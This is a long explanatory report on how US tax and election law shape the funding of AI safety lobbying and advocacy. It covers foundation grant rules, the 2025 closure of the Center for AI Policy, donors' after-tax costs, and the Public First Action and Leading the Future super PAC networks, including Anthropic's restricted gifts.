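Open Philanthropy also recommended $3 million over two years to the Center for Responsible Innovation, ARI's sister charity. ARI received an equal commitment, which could fund anything a 501(c)(4) can do, not only work that a charity can do.

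The Action Fund's other grants show more clearly what foundation money cannot pay for. Kindora, a website for grant seekers, lists their stated purposes. Competitive Markets Action received $629,000 for "farm bill advocacy" in 2024, and the previous year's list includes $580,000 for its work against the EATS Act. Californians Against Pandemics earlier received $3 million for a ballot initiative. If Good Ventures had paid for the farm bill work and all of it was lobbying, it would have owed $125,800 in tax.

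Only about $3.8 million of the $16.8 million in 2024 grants on the list went to groups working on AI, and ARI received more than three-quarters of that. The rest of the AI money went to things like a cybersecurity bootcamp, prizes at a machine learning conference and $400,000 in general support for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. These figures are probably incomplete, because Grantable puts the Action Fund's total giving at $37.4 million. Grants to foreign groups, which appear on a separate schedule of the tax return, may explain much of the difference.

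The foundation has continued to give larger sums to research groups. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* records $2.8 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI, seven times what the Action Fund gave it in 2024. The Centre planned to spend the money on research and on training people to enter the field, both of which a foundation can pay for.

The Action Fund also lobbies in its own name. Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, found two reports for the second quarter of 2026, each disclosing $110,000 with the lobbying firm Kyle House Group. Neither gives a subject, so the lobbying may not have been about AI. Because the amounts are identical, one report may be a corrected version of the other.

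### Donor-advised funds, employer matching and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The money in a donor-advised fund legally belongs to the public charity that runs the fund. The donor, who has already taken the tax deduction, can only recommend grants. Section 4945 does not apply to that charity, but a similar provision, section 4966, does. It puts a 20 percent tax on grants from these funds to individuals. The same tax applies to grants to most organizations other than public charities, unless the grant is for charitable work and the charity running the fund exercises expenditure responsibility. A donor could therefore recommend $100,000 in general support for the Center for AI Safety, but could recommend a grant to its Action Fund only for charitable work, such as a workshop, and under a signed agreement.

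Grants for lobbying are possible in principle. In its 2004 letter, the IRS wrote that a community foundation, a public charity that typically manages many donors' funds, may earmark a grant to another charity for lobbying if it counts the money toward its own lobbying limit. The letter does not discuss donor-advised accounts, but its reasoning should apply to them too. However, under the 501(h) election, a charity that holds billions of dollars for thousands of donors has a lobbying limit of at most $1 million a year, so it has good reason to refuse any single donor who wants to use part of it.

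Employer matching usually favors charities too. Many companies match employees' gifts only to 501(c)(3)s, so an employee's $1,000 gift to an AI safety charity may bring it $2,000, while the same gift to a 501(c)(4) brings $1,000. If the company matches through a corporate foundation, section 4945 applies, and the foundation cannot match an unrestricted gift to a 501(c)(4). If the company pays from its own account, no tax rule prevents the match and the restriction is company policy, but the company would give up its charitable deduction for the match.

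The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and other donors, mostly for work on threats to humanity's survival. As with Coefficient Giving, a 501(c)(4) can lobby with a grant from a donor's personal money, but not with one from a private foundation or donor-advised fund. Federal law also bars foreign nationals who are not permanent US residents from funding campaign spending. Tallinn is Estonian, so a 501(c)(4) that took his money would have to make sure that none of it paid for campaign advertisements.

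### What the law prevents and what funders choose

In 2017, Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy gave mostly to charities. It was "in principle agnostic" about a group's tax status and had already recommended some grants to 501(c)(4)s. It supported them when they seemed as cost-effective as grants to charities "despite their less generous tax treatment". On this reasoning, a lobbying group has to be better than a research charity by enough to make up for the lost deduction. That is a judgment about value, so a funder who thought AI legislation was urgent could decide differently under the same law.

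Karnofsky did not rule out election spending either. He could imagine recommending support for candidates for district attorney who favored criminal justice reform.

Karnofsky had a separate concern about reputation. GiveWell was known for careful and fairly uncontroversial recommendations, and he did not want it to be damaged by Open Philanthropy's work, which was more open to dispute. The two organizations therefore took different names and separated their finances. Karnofsky was writing about controversial grants in general, not lobbying, but the same worry applies to a foundation whose name appears beside a campaign for a contested bill. Complying with section 4945 does not remove this risk, so a funder may turn down a legal general support grant because the charity has become politically awkward.

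The choice with the largest effect is the donor's decision, before any grant, about which entity will receive the money. In the year to June 2023, Moskovitz gave Good Ventures $1.91 billion, nearly all of it in shares. The Action Fund received $77.7 million from all its donors in 2023, about 4 percent as much. Moskovitz could legally have divided the money differently, though his deduction would have been smaller. Once the foundation had the shares, he could not reverse that choice. Even if its directors later decided that an AI bill mattered more than anything else they funded, they could not use that money to hire a lobbyist without paying the tax.

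## The closure of the Center for AI Policy and the shortage of non-deductible money

The Center for AI Policy was a 501(c)(4) in Washington that pressed Congress to pass strict safety laws for the most advanced AI systems. By early 2025 it had ten staff and a budget of about $1.6 million a year. It closed around June 2025, after most of the large AI safety funders had declined to fund it.

### Two years in Congress

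Four volunteers with no political experience started the Center in June 2023, and it registered its first lobbyist that December. Impala lists $673,200 in revenue and $301,500 in spending on the Center's 2024 return. Two of the three board members listed there, Nate Soares of MIRI and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, worked at AI safety charities.

Jason Green-Lowe, a former product safety lawyer who ran the Center, counted 406 meetings with congressional offices by May 2025. Two lobbyists covered all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees. Three offices accepted the Center's edits to their draft bills, but Green-Lowe would not name the offices, and none of the bills passed. The Center endorsed about a dozen bills and was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for companies that sell synthetic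 DNA. It also endorsed two candidates for Congress, which a charity may not do.

The Center's main proposal was its model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024), the "sweeping" bill would have set up a full system for regulating advanced AI. In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Green-Lowe listed permits for developers, monitoring of AI hardware, changes to liability law, a new government office and emergency powers. In April 2025 the Center rewrote the bill to appeal to Republicans. The new version relied more on private auditors, backed by a small office that could block the release of an AI system if an audit fell short.

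The Center did all its lobbying through its own staff. Legis1 puts its lobbying spending at $483,720 over nine reports, from December 2023 to early 2025. A later Legis1 summary gives $531,720 over eight reports. The two totals conflict, but both are roughly half a million dollars.

In the first quarter of 2025 the Center reported $77,591 of lobbying, about a fifth of its spending. The rest went to work such as briefings, policy papers, press relations and organizing students, most of which a charity can do freely. At that pace the Center would have spent about $310,000 a year on lobbying. A charity with the same budget that had made the 501(h) election could have spent $230,000 on lobbying without owing tax. It would have owed about $20,000 on the excess and kept its exemption. The comparison is rough, because disclosure law and tax law count lobbying differently. Still, apart from the endorsements,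 the Center could have done nearly all its work as a charity and offered its donors a deduction.

### Thirty days of money

Fundraising was easy in 2024. Green-Lowe recalled donors writing six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. He spent about 80 hours recruiting an employee and about one hour raising that person's first year of pay. The Center reached its full size in January 2025, and then its funding fell by more than half.

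In May he published an appeal. The Center had $150,000 left and needed $133,000 a month. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and several others had refused to fund it. Each of the five remaining possible sources had a problem. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported the Center before, had announced limits on its grants to 501(c)(4)s and would probably not pay before September. A private donor had pledged money to a sister charity that the Center was setting up, but the IRS had not finished processing the new charity.

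The Center took online gifts of up to $10,000, so it would have needed 160 gifts of that size to cover a year. Potential donors also had reason to hesitate, because a gift made in the last month would achieve little if the Center closed anyway, and the many refusals from funders suggested that they knew something the public did not.

The Center lobbied until shortly before it closed, and reported $74,165 in lobbying for the second quarter of 2025, according to Legis1. Its corporation and website remained, but it could no longer pay anyone.

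### Why the funders refused

The director blamed grantmakers' preference for research. He estimated that the field had three AI governance researchers for every advocate. He also reviewed the public biographies of grantmaking staff at five large AI safety funders and counted the equivalent of 19 researchers and 5 people with political experience. In his view, people who had spent their careers writing papers found research proposals easier to judge and more comfortable to support. He complained that none of the funders scored applications against written criteria, so nobody could check whether this preference was affecting decisions.

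The count depends heavily on his categories. He treated recent graduates as researchers and counted people with about a year of political work as 15 percent of a full expert. Even an exact ratio would not prove bias, since funders might prefer research for good reasons. His complaint about criteria is better supported. When a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told him that no functional fund used formal criteria, he replied with published scoring sheets from several foundations.

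Open Philanthropy's rejection email is the best evidence of what a major funder thought. Open Philanthropy praised the Center's policy ideas but doubted its political skill and found its lobbying record too weak. It also set an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4)s in general because "heightened sensitivities and less favorable tax treatment make donor dollars scarce". No law prevented the grant. Open Philanthropy could have recommended it to its own Action Fund, which had enough money at the end of 2024 to cover the Center's annual budget 25 times.

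People close to the Center also blame it. A former research fellow wrote that the Center had hired too fast, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. Several people who knew the funding world told the fellow that these failings mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. The fellow said nobody really knew whether the Center's work had made a difference.

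When the Center published its model bill in 2024, one critic in the AI safety community admired its honesty but warned that promoting a bill with no supporters lined up could make regulation look like a fringe idea. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund thought the Center conflated the worry that AI systems are unreliable with the worry that they might one day kill everyone. The Center's director replied by citing three recent articles in which the Center had plainly stated the second worry.

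Some supporters suspected that funders who owned shares in AI companies did not want effective lobbying against those companies. Jaan Tallinn does not fit this theory well, since he invested early in Anthropic and still funded the Center.

The refusals were not made independently. One of the people who recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted mostly deferring to contacts in Washington. If several funders asked the same few contacts, one poor opinion could have lost the Center several grants. Funders were still willing to pay for some lobbying, since they supported other groups during this period, including ARI and Encode. Most likely, funders thought the Center was decent but not among the best, and there was too little non-deductible money to support a group with that reputation.

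### How large the shortage is

| Organization | Work | Money in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | Trains AI safety researchers | Nearly $40 million from Coefficient Giving |
| Redwood Research | Research on controlling AI systems | $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving |
| FAR.AI | Technical safety research | More than $30 million from several funders |
| BlueDot Impact | Courses and training | $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving |
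| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Lobbying | About $420,000 in reported lobbying |
| AI Policy Network | Lobbying | $349,000 in reported lobbying, first three quarters |
| Center for AI Policy | Lobbying | $152,000 in reported lobbying, first half |

The often-cited $310,000 total for the Action Fund covers only its own staff. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk, adds $110,000 for an outside firm, though its automated check could not confirm the total against Senate records. The AI Policy Network figure, from Legis1, includes $85,000 for an outside firm. A second-quarter report in the U.S. Senate (2025) database, apparently from Encode, adds $50,000. Together these reports total about $970,000, excluding ARI and several missing quarters.

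The table exaggerates the gap because it compares whole grants, some of which may cover several years, with only the part of each lobbying group's budget reported as lobbying. At both the Center and the Action Fund, that part was about a fifth. Comparing budgets is fairer. The Action Fund and ARI each spent around $2.5 million in 2024, and the Center planned to spend $1.6 million in 2025. These budgets total about $6.6 million for three of the main lobbying groups, compared with about $132 million for the four research and training groups, a ratio of one to twenty.

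Estimates for the whole field are much less precise. The Center's former research fellow found that less than 2 percent of publicly listed AI safety grants went to direct advocacy. Allowing for unlisted grants, the fellow was 90 percent confident that the true share was between 1 and 15 percent. A best guess of 2.5 percent, applied to a guess of $800 million for all AI safety spending, gives $20 million a year for direct advocacy. The fellow's full ranges give anywhere from $4 million to $300 million.

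Industry spending on AI lobbying is also easy to overstate. Eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, but that total includes lobbying on taxes, antitrust and other issues. OpenAI is a better comparison because AI is its whole business. It spent $2.99 million in 2025, up from $260,000 in 2023, and the 2025 figure is three times the combined total in the safety groups' reports.

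Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 3,570 of the 13,699 federal lobbyists in 2025 worked on AI at least once, or 26 percent, up from 11 percent in 2020. According to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, which draws on an analysis by the research group OpenSecrets, 774 organizations lobbied on AI that year. They came from across the economy, and many must have had no objection to safety rules, but they all wanted time from the same congressional staff as the Center's two lobbyists.

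### What a gift costs the donor from 2026

Two changes to federal tax law took effect in 2026. Donors who itemize can now deduct only the part of their yearly giving that exceeds 0.5 percent of their income, and donors in the top bracket save at most 35 cents for each dollar they deduct. For a top-bracket donor:

after-tax cost = gift − 35% × (gift − 0.5% of income)

Suppose a donor with an income of $5 million gives $1 million in cash to an AI safety charity. The first $25,000 is not deductible. Deducting the remaining $975,000 saves her $341,250 in tax, so the gift costs her $658,750. She would be as well off giving $658,750 to a 501(c)(4). If a state deduction saved her another 10 cents on the dollar, the charity gift would cost her about $559,000, and so would the equivalent 501(c)(4) gift.

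If a donor's total charitable giving for the year does not exceed the floor, giving to a charity has no tax advantage over giving to a lobbying group. An engineer with an income of $3 million has a floor of $15,000. If $15,000 is all she gives, she pays the full amount either way. But the floor applies once a year, not to each gift, so if she has already given $15,000 to other charities, every further dollar she gives to a charity is deductible.

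Many employees of AI companies hold their wealth in shares that have risen in value, and the calculation is different for gifts of such shares. Suppose the donor with $5 million of income has held shares for more than a year that are now worth $1 million and cost her almost nothing. If she sold them, she would pay federal tax of 23.8 percent on the gain and keep $762,000. If she gives them to a public charity, she avoids that tax and still deducts their full value, saving $341,250. Giving the shares therefore leaves her only $420,750 worse off than selling them.

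A gift of shares to a 501(c)(4) also avoids the tax on the gain but brings no deduction, so each dollar of shares costs her 76 cents. At a cost of $420,750, she can give the 501(c)(4) about $552,000 in shares. If she sells the shares first and gives the cash, the 501(c)(4) gets only $420,750. Giving the shares to a super PAC has no advantage over selling them first, because tax law treats a gift of shares to a political organization as a sale and taxes the donor on the gain.

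| Gift to a charity | Donor's income | Cost to the donor | 501(c)(4) gift with the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 in cash, her only gift | $3 million | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| $100,000 in cash, her only gift | $3 million | $70,250 | $70,250 |
| $1 million in cash | $5 million | $658,750 | $658,750 |
| $1 million in shares | $5 million | $420,750 | $552,000 in shares |

The result for shares assumes that she would otherwise sell them. If she planned to hold them until she died, her heirs would generally owe no tax on the gain, and the equivalent gift would again be $658,750. Donating shares in a private company also involves complications such as an appraisal and the company's limits on transfers. A donor who gives them to a private foundation can usually deduct only what she paid for them. Many employees will therefore use a donor-advised fund, which gives them the full deduction but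 makes it very hard to support a lobbying group later.

To make up for the lost deduction, a dollar spent by the 501(c)(4) has to do about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar spent by the charity if the donor gives cash, and about 1.8 times as much if she gives shares. If her employer matches gifts to charities one for one, the second figure rises to 3.6. These disadvantages matter, but they are too small to explain why the research and training groups received twenty times as much as the lobbying groups. Most of the gap must come from money that donors had already put into foundations and donor-advised funds, and from what funders want to support.

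### Tax status or advocacy

Tax status may not be the main obstacle to funding. One long-time donor in the field argues that advocacy charities such as PauseAI US and Palisade are also short of money, because most big funders avoid public campaigning about catastrophic risk whatever the group's legal form. PauseAI US fits this view, since its 2024 budget was tiny even though foundations could have paid for nearly all its work that year without owing tax.

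Others reply that legal form still matters, because a 501(c)(4) loses whole categories of donors before anyone considers its merits. The Long-Term Future Fund seems never to have supported one, and Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, leaves them out of its AI recommendations. Both accounts can be true of the Center, since most funders disliked advocacy and many could not easily fund a group with its legal form.

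Funders have serious reasons to prefer research. A weak paper usually wastes only money, whereas clumsy lobbying can tie AI safety to one political party or help pass a bad law that Congress never repeals. A poor advocate can also use up the little time congressional staff have for the subject. These risks are a reason to demand more of an advocacy group's leaders, which is close to what Open Philanthropy told the Center.

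The advocates answer that AI is becoming partisan anyway, and that careful groups that talk to both parties may slow this. They also think the field has more ideas than it can use. The Center's director listed eleven proposals from researchers that nobody had turned into full legislative text, let alone taken to Congress.

The disagreement is about what is holding back good AI laws. More research helps if nobody yet knows what a good law should require, while more advocacy helps if proposals exist but legislators have never heard of them. Whether bills pass within two years is a poor test of either view, because Congress often does nothing on a subject until a crisis. Green-Lowe thought that Congress had been ready to listen in spring 2023, when prominent researchers and executives warned it about AI, but that the safety movement had lacked both a concrete bill and the contacts to use the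 opportunity. He built the Center to be ready for the next one. Its value is hard to judge because a group of this kind can look useless for years before such an opportunity comes.

### Political money in 2026

Donors made large non-deductible gifts in 2026, but mostly to groups that work on public campaigns and elections. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards. That gift equaled the best guess for a year's spending on direct AI safety advocacy.

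There is little sign that the small lobbying groups shared in this. The AI Policy Network was reportedly funded for most of the year. The Secure AI Project was seeking money for 2026 and 2027, and fundraisers still listed the Center for AI Safety Action Fund among the groups most in need of gifts. Coefficient Giving's public list of AI grants for 2025 has 158 entries. Donors who searched it found policy research groups but no 501(c)(4). The list may be incomplete and might not include grants from Coefficient's own Action Fund.

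The new political money also competes with lobbying for the same donors. For a donor who has already decided to give up the deduction, a cash gift costs the same per dollar whether it goes to a lobbying group, a super PAC or a candidate. One adviser to AI safety donors estimates that the best gifts to politicians and political committees do about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s, and has offered to guide donors who want to give at least $20,000 this way. A donor who believed this estimate would give nothing to a group like the Center for AI Policy. The adviser has not published the calculation behind it.

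## Public First Action: a nonprofit that funds super PACs

Public First Action announced in June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million, about fifty times the yearly budget of the Center for AI Policy. Both groups chose the 501(c)(4) form and pressed for stricter AI laws, but Public First Action also gives part of its money to three super PACs that campaign for and against candidates. Most of its donors are not publicly known.

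### The four organizations

Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, and Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, founded the network in late 2025. Both are former members of Congress, and Carson is also the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation. They set out to counter Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who want lighter regulation. OpenAI's president and investors in the company had funded that super PAC since August 2025, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an article in The Intercept.

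The nonprofit Public First Action may lobby, commission polls and advertise about AI. Its super PACs divide the election work, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC is bipartisan.

With a separate committee for each party, a network can praise candidates in words that would offend the other party's voters. The rival network is set up the same way. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one advertisement that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

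### From a donor to an advertisement

If a donor gives Public First Action $100,000 without conditions, the nonprofit can send the money to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which can buy an advertisement for a House candidate. The super PAC must report the contribution to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but it lists Public First Action as the contributor. The nonprofit must list its payment to the super PAC on Schedule C of its tax return, but the return appears long after the election and the IRS removes donors' names from the public copy, so voters can trace the money only as far as the nonprofit.

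If she gives the $100,000 to Public First PAC instead, that committee reports her name. It may then pass the money to Jobs and Democracy PAC. A voter would need both committees' reports to trace the advertisement to her.

According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026 and sent $3.3 million of it to Jobs and Democracy PAC, so it mainly passes on money from donors who accept being named. Jobs and Democracy PAC also received nearly $10 million from the nonprofit that quarter, which means about three-quarters of what the network gave it came from donors whom voters could not identify.

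The first route is legal only if the nonprofit decides for itself to pass the money on. Federal law forbids giving in another person's name, so a donor who told Public First Action to forward her gift to a super PAC would break the law unless the reports named her. In 2017 the American Conservative Union, also a 501(c)(4), and others agreed to pay a $350,000 penalty over a gift of about $1.7 million that passed through the group to a super PAC.

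### Citizens United and SpeechNow

Two court decisions from 2010 make the network possible. One of them, *Citizens United*, allows Public First Action, a corporation, to spend its own money on election advertisements. The Supreme Court reasoned that spending independent of a candidate does not corrupt the candidate or create the appearance of corruption.

Two months later, a federal appeals court applied that reasoning to gifts in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. SpeechNow wanted to buy independent advertisements with gifts from individuals that exceeded the legal limit at the time, $5,000 a year. The court held that if independent spending does not corrupt, neither do gifts to a group that only spends independently. The FEC soon confirmed that super PACs could also take unlimited gifts from corporations, which is why Jobs and Democracy PAC can accept $10 million from a nonprofit.

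In *Citizens United*, eight of the nine justices upheld the disclosure rules. Donors can still stay anonymous because of a gap between two laws, according to *Amici Curiae Brief* (2026), a court filing by the watchdog groups Campaign Legal Center and CREW. Election law requires a super PAC to name its donors, but tax law lets a 501(c)(4) that gives to the super PAC keep its own donors private. According to the brief, groups with undisclosed donors have spent more than $4.3 billion on elections since 2010.

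### How much election work a 501(c)(4) may do

The tax code requires a social welfare organization to operate "exclusively" for social welfare, and election work does not count as social welfare. Under the Treasury's regulation, "exclusively" means "primarily", so a 501(c)(4) may do election work as long as this is not its main activity. The regulation does not explain how to measure that or set a limit. Chung notes that the IRS considers money, staff and volunteer time, buildings and equipment, and the purposes of the work.

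Suggested limits vary widely. Steptoe's *The State of Play for 501(c)(4)s* reports suggestions of 30 and 40 percent, in addition to the 50 percent the IRS has indicated in the past. Covington's *Tax Exemption and Constitutional Vagueness* (2025) finds official thresholds as low as 10 percent.

The differences are large for a group of this size. Public First Action had raised about $100 million after a further gift in July 2026. If it spent that much in one year, the various readings would allow the following:

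| Reading of the rule | Most it could spend on elections |
|---|---|
| 49 percent | $49 million |
| 40 percent | $40 million |
| 30 percent | $30 million |
| 10 percent | $10 million |
| None, the reading that Campaign Legal Center and CREW want | $0 |

The nonprofit had sent its super PACs roughly $15 million by the end of June. That amount is well within the limit under the first three readings but exceeds it under the last two. It doesn't include any election advertising the nonprofit paid for directly.

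*Freedom Path v. IRS* may produce a clearer rule. Freedom Path, a small Texas group, applied for 501(c)(4) status in 2011 and told the IRS that it would not spend anything on elections. The IRS later calculated that in 2012 the group had put 84 percent of its direct spending, about $782,000, into advertisements and mailings that helped Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah or attacked his challenger. Freedom Path's own definition of election work counted only messages that openly asked for votes, which lowered the share to 39 percent. The group would exceed a 49 percent limit under the IRS's definition but not under its own, so the definition of election work matters as much as the percentage.

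In September 2025 Judge Jia Cobb ruled that the IRS's standards were unconstitutionally vague as applied to Freedom Path. She wrote that the agency "cannot even agree with itself" on how much election work is too much. According to Thomson Reuters' *Cloudy Future for 501(c)(4) Orgs*, she noted that the IRS had sometimes used 49 percent and sometimes a test of whether the activity was "more than insubstantial".

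Cobb could not simply send the question back to the IRS. The agency proposed clearer rules in 2013 but dropped them after a record number of public comments, and Congress has since barred it from spending money on new ones. She instead asked both sides for workable standards. Freedom Path's proposals included a 49 percent limit, while the IRS proposed that election work be no substantial part of a group's activities. Law360's *Freedom Path, Inc v. Internal Revenue Service et al* reports that the government asked her at a May 2026 hearing not to set a bright-line test.

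A federal appeals court moved toward a stricter reading in 2024, when it denied 501(c)(4) status to Memorial Hermann, a health care group, and held that a single substantial purpose outside social welfare disqualifies an organization. The case did not involve elections, and Chung doubts that the stricter wording changes much in practice, but Covington interprets the decision to mean that 49 percent is too high.

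An adverse tax ruling would hurt Public First Action less than it would hurt a charity, because its donors have no deduction to lose. It would mostly lose its donors' anonymity, since a group that exists to influence elections belongs under section 527, which requires it to name its donors. Similarly, election law requires a group whose major purpose is electing candidates to register with the FEC as a political committee. To avoid both outcomes, Public First Action needs to do a substantial amount of other work each year.

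The vagueness also allows selective enforcement, as when the IRS acted against the Sierra Club in 1966. Steptoe cites an October 2025 Wall Street Journal report that the Trump administration wanted allies in the IRS's criminal division to pursue left-leaning groups. Public First Action has a Republican co-founder, but it opposes the administration's preference for light regulation. Because nobody has set a specific limit, the group cannot prove in advance that it complies.

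### The tax on election spending

A 501(c)(4) that spends on elections, directly or through a super PAC, can owe tax under section 527(f). The tax is 21 percent of the group's election spending or its net investment income, whichever is smaller.

tax = 21% × the smaller of (election spending, net investment income)

Freedom Path owed no tax because it had no investment income, according to Midpage's *Freedom Path, Inc. v. Internal Revenue Service* (2019). Public First Action could owe more, since Carson put its cash at more than $50 million in April 2026. If that sum earned 4 percent, or $2 million a year, and the group spent at least $2 million on elections, it would owe about $420,000. Spending another $10 million on elections would not increase the tax. A group can avoid the tax by running its election work through a separate fund, but the fund must disclose its donors.

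### Money from foreigners and federal contractors

The federal ban on foreign campaign money, which also restricts what Jaan Tallinn's gifts can pay for, covers federal, state and local elections. Public First Action must therefore keep any foreign gift away from its super PACs. State laws may be stricter. Under a 2024 Connecticut law that Steptoe describes, a 501(c)(4) that got at least 20 percent of its income from foreign owners in its latest tax year may not spend on that state's candidate elections or ballot measures. Keeping the foreign money in a separate account does not avoid the Connecticut ban, because the 20 percent test applies to the organization's total income.

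A second ban prevents companies that hold or are negotiating federal contracts from contributing in federal elections, including to super PACs. In 2017 the FEC fined Suffolk Construction, a Massachusetts builder, $34,000 for giving $200,000 to a super PAC. The ban does not cover state elections or personal contributions by a contractor's executives and employees.

This ban matters to AI companies because many of them sell to the government. *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, a commentary from the AI news outlet Transformer, reports that the AI search company Perplexity, a federal contractor, gave Leading the Future $100,000 through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI.

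### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action on February 12 (Anthropic, 2026). It said it wanted to support public education and AI safeguards, and that "vast resources" were flowing to groups on the other side. It did not mention any limit on how the nonprofit could use the money. Reporters assumed the gift was for campaigns. *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, a Bloomberg story by Birnbaum, presented it as help in the fight against Leading the Future.

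The assumption lasted about two months, until reporters at Transformer asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the ban on contributions by federal contractors. A spokesperson replied that the company had restricted the money "from being used to influence federal elections", according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had said so before.

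Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million on July 21 and this time published the restriction. It said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. The restriction is broader than the one in the April statement, which mentioned only federal elections, and broader than the contractor ban requires.

On the day of the first gift, Public First Action announced its own advertisements supporting Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator who was running for governor of Tennessee. Anthropic's money could have paid for them under the April wording, but the state part of the July wording would rule that out if the advertisements count as election work.

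It is often hard to tell whether an advertisement counts as political activity. Public First Action ran one saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to call him and urge him to stand firm on AI safeguards. Transformer wrote that the ad might fall outside the IRS definition because it does not tell viewers how to vote. The IRS test is broader than that and weighs eleven factors, including whether the message names a candidate, when it runs, and whether it targets that candidate's voters. The IRS also considers the first two for charities. Other factors weigh against treating an ad as political, such as whether it concerns a specific bill or addresses the candidate only as an official who can act on it. A donor who restricts a gift therefore has to agree with the recipient on which definition applies.

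Restricted money can clearly pay for other work. In July, the group began a campaign to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Anthropic's gifts could pay for all of it, as long as the campaign did not promote candidates, and they could also pay for lobbying.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave without such a restriction. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reports that he gave Public First PAC $1 million in May, which the PAC can spend for or against candidates. The contractor ban did not apply because the money was his own. Giving to the super PAC rather than the nonprofit also meant that the FEC would publish his name.

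### Whether restricted gifts free up other money

A restriction on a donation controls how the recipient spends that money, but not how it spends money from other donors. Suppose a 501(c)(4) has $60 million from other donors and plans to spend $40 million on public education and $20 million on elections. A company then gives it $20 million for education only.

The group could raise its education budget to $60 million and leave its election budget alone. The gift would then have the effect the company describes. Or the group could keep education at $40 million, use the gift to pay for half of that, and move the money this frees up to elections. Election spending could then rise from $20 million to $39.2 million, or 49 percent of the new total, without any of the company's money going to a campaign.

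The gift also raises Public First Action's limit on election spending. Under the 49 percent reading, a 501(c)(4) may spend about 96 cents on elections for every dollar it spends on other things. If the group spends Anthropic's $40 million on education, it may spend up to $38 million of other donors' money on candidates. Under a 10 percent reading, it could spend only $4.4 million.

Taken at face value, the restriction still limits the nonprofit's election spending to what its other donors give, and some of those donors would have paid for elections anyway. Transformer argued that the news made the network look weaker than people had believed, "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger". It also argued that Public First Action had gained from the mistaken belief that a rich AI company stood behind its super PACs, which may have attracted other donors and reassured politicians who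 wanted to support regulation.

The figures for the first half of 2026 suggest that Anthropic's money did not determine the level of election spending. Public First Action's own total implies that other donors had given about $60 million by late June, although this may include pledges and gifts made directly to the super PACs. The nonprofit had sent the super PACs only about $15 million. Unless many other donors also set conditions, it had chosen to hold plenty of unrestricted money or spend it elsewhere. The case for substitution would be stronger if it had spent nearly all of its other money on candidates.

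The law does not address this question, just as it does not address who pays for the lobbying in a project that a foundation supports. Outsiders can do a rough check once Public First Action publishes its return for 2026. If the total election spending on Schedule C exceeds everything it received other than Anthropic's $40 million, the restriction has failed.

### Leading the Future and Build American AI

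Leading the Future also collects money centrally and passes it to partisan committees, Think Big PAC for Democrats and American Mission PAC for Republicans. But its central organization is a super PAC, so it must name its donors. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) lists the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among its main donors. Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm supplied all $25 million that Leading the Future raised in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

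| | Public First Action's network | Leading the Future's network |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form of the central organization | 501(c)(4) | Super PAC |
| Must it name its donors? | No | Yes |
| Fundraising total it announced | More than $80 million by late June 2026 | More than $140 million by April 2026 |
| Money the central organization passed on | About $15 million to its super PACs by the end of June | $47 million to other committees by October 14 |

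Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*, which draws on FEC data, reports that the central super PAC had received $76 million by October 14 and spent nothing on its own independent election advertising. The super PAC gave $47 million to other committees, so adding that amount to those committees' spending would count the same dollars twice.

The $76 million is also well short of the $140 million the network had announced six months earlier. Gifts made directly to the affiliated committees and pledges not yet paid may explain much of the gap. Some of the money may also have gone to Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4), which does not disclose its donors.

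The group Build American AI campaigns for the industry's preferred federal rules. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found that the group had received $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025 and had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on online ads asking people to sign up as supporters. It then presented the 500,000 names it collected as a grassroots movement.

In Leading the Future's case, the known money flows from the super PAC to the nonprofit, Build American AI, the reverse of Public First Action's arrangement. The donors behind the $500,000 are public because the super PAC reports its donors. Other people or companies may have given to Build American AI without being disclosed, but as of spring 2026 Transformer had found no sign that the nonprofit was sending money to super PACs. So Leading the Future's donor secrecy mostly covers issue spending, while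 Public First Action's also covers election spending.

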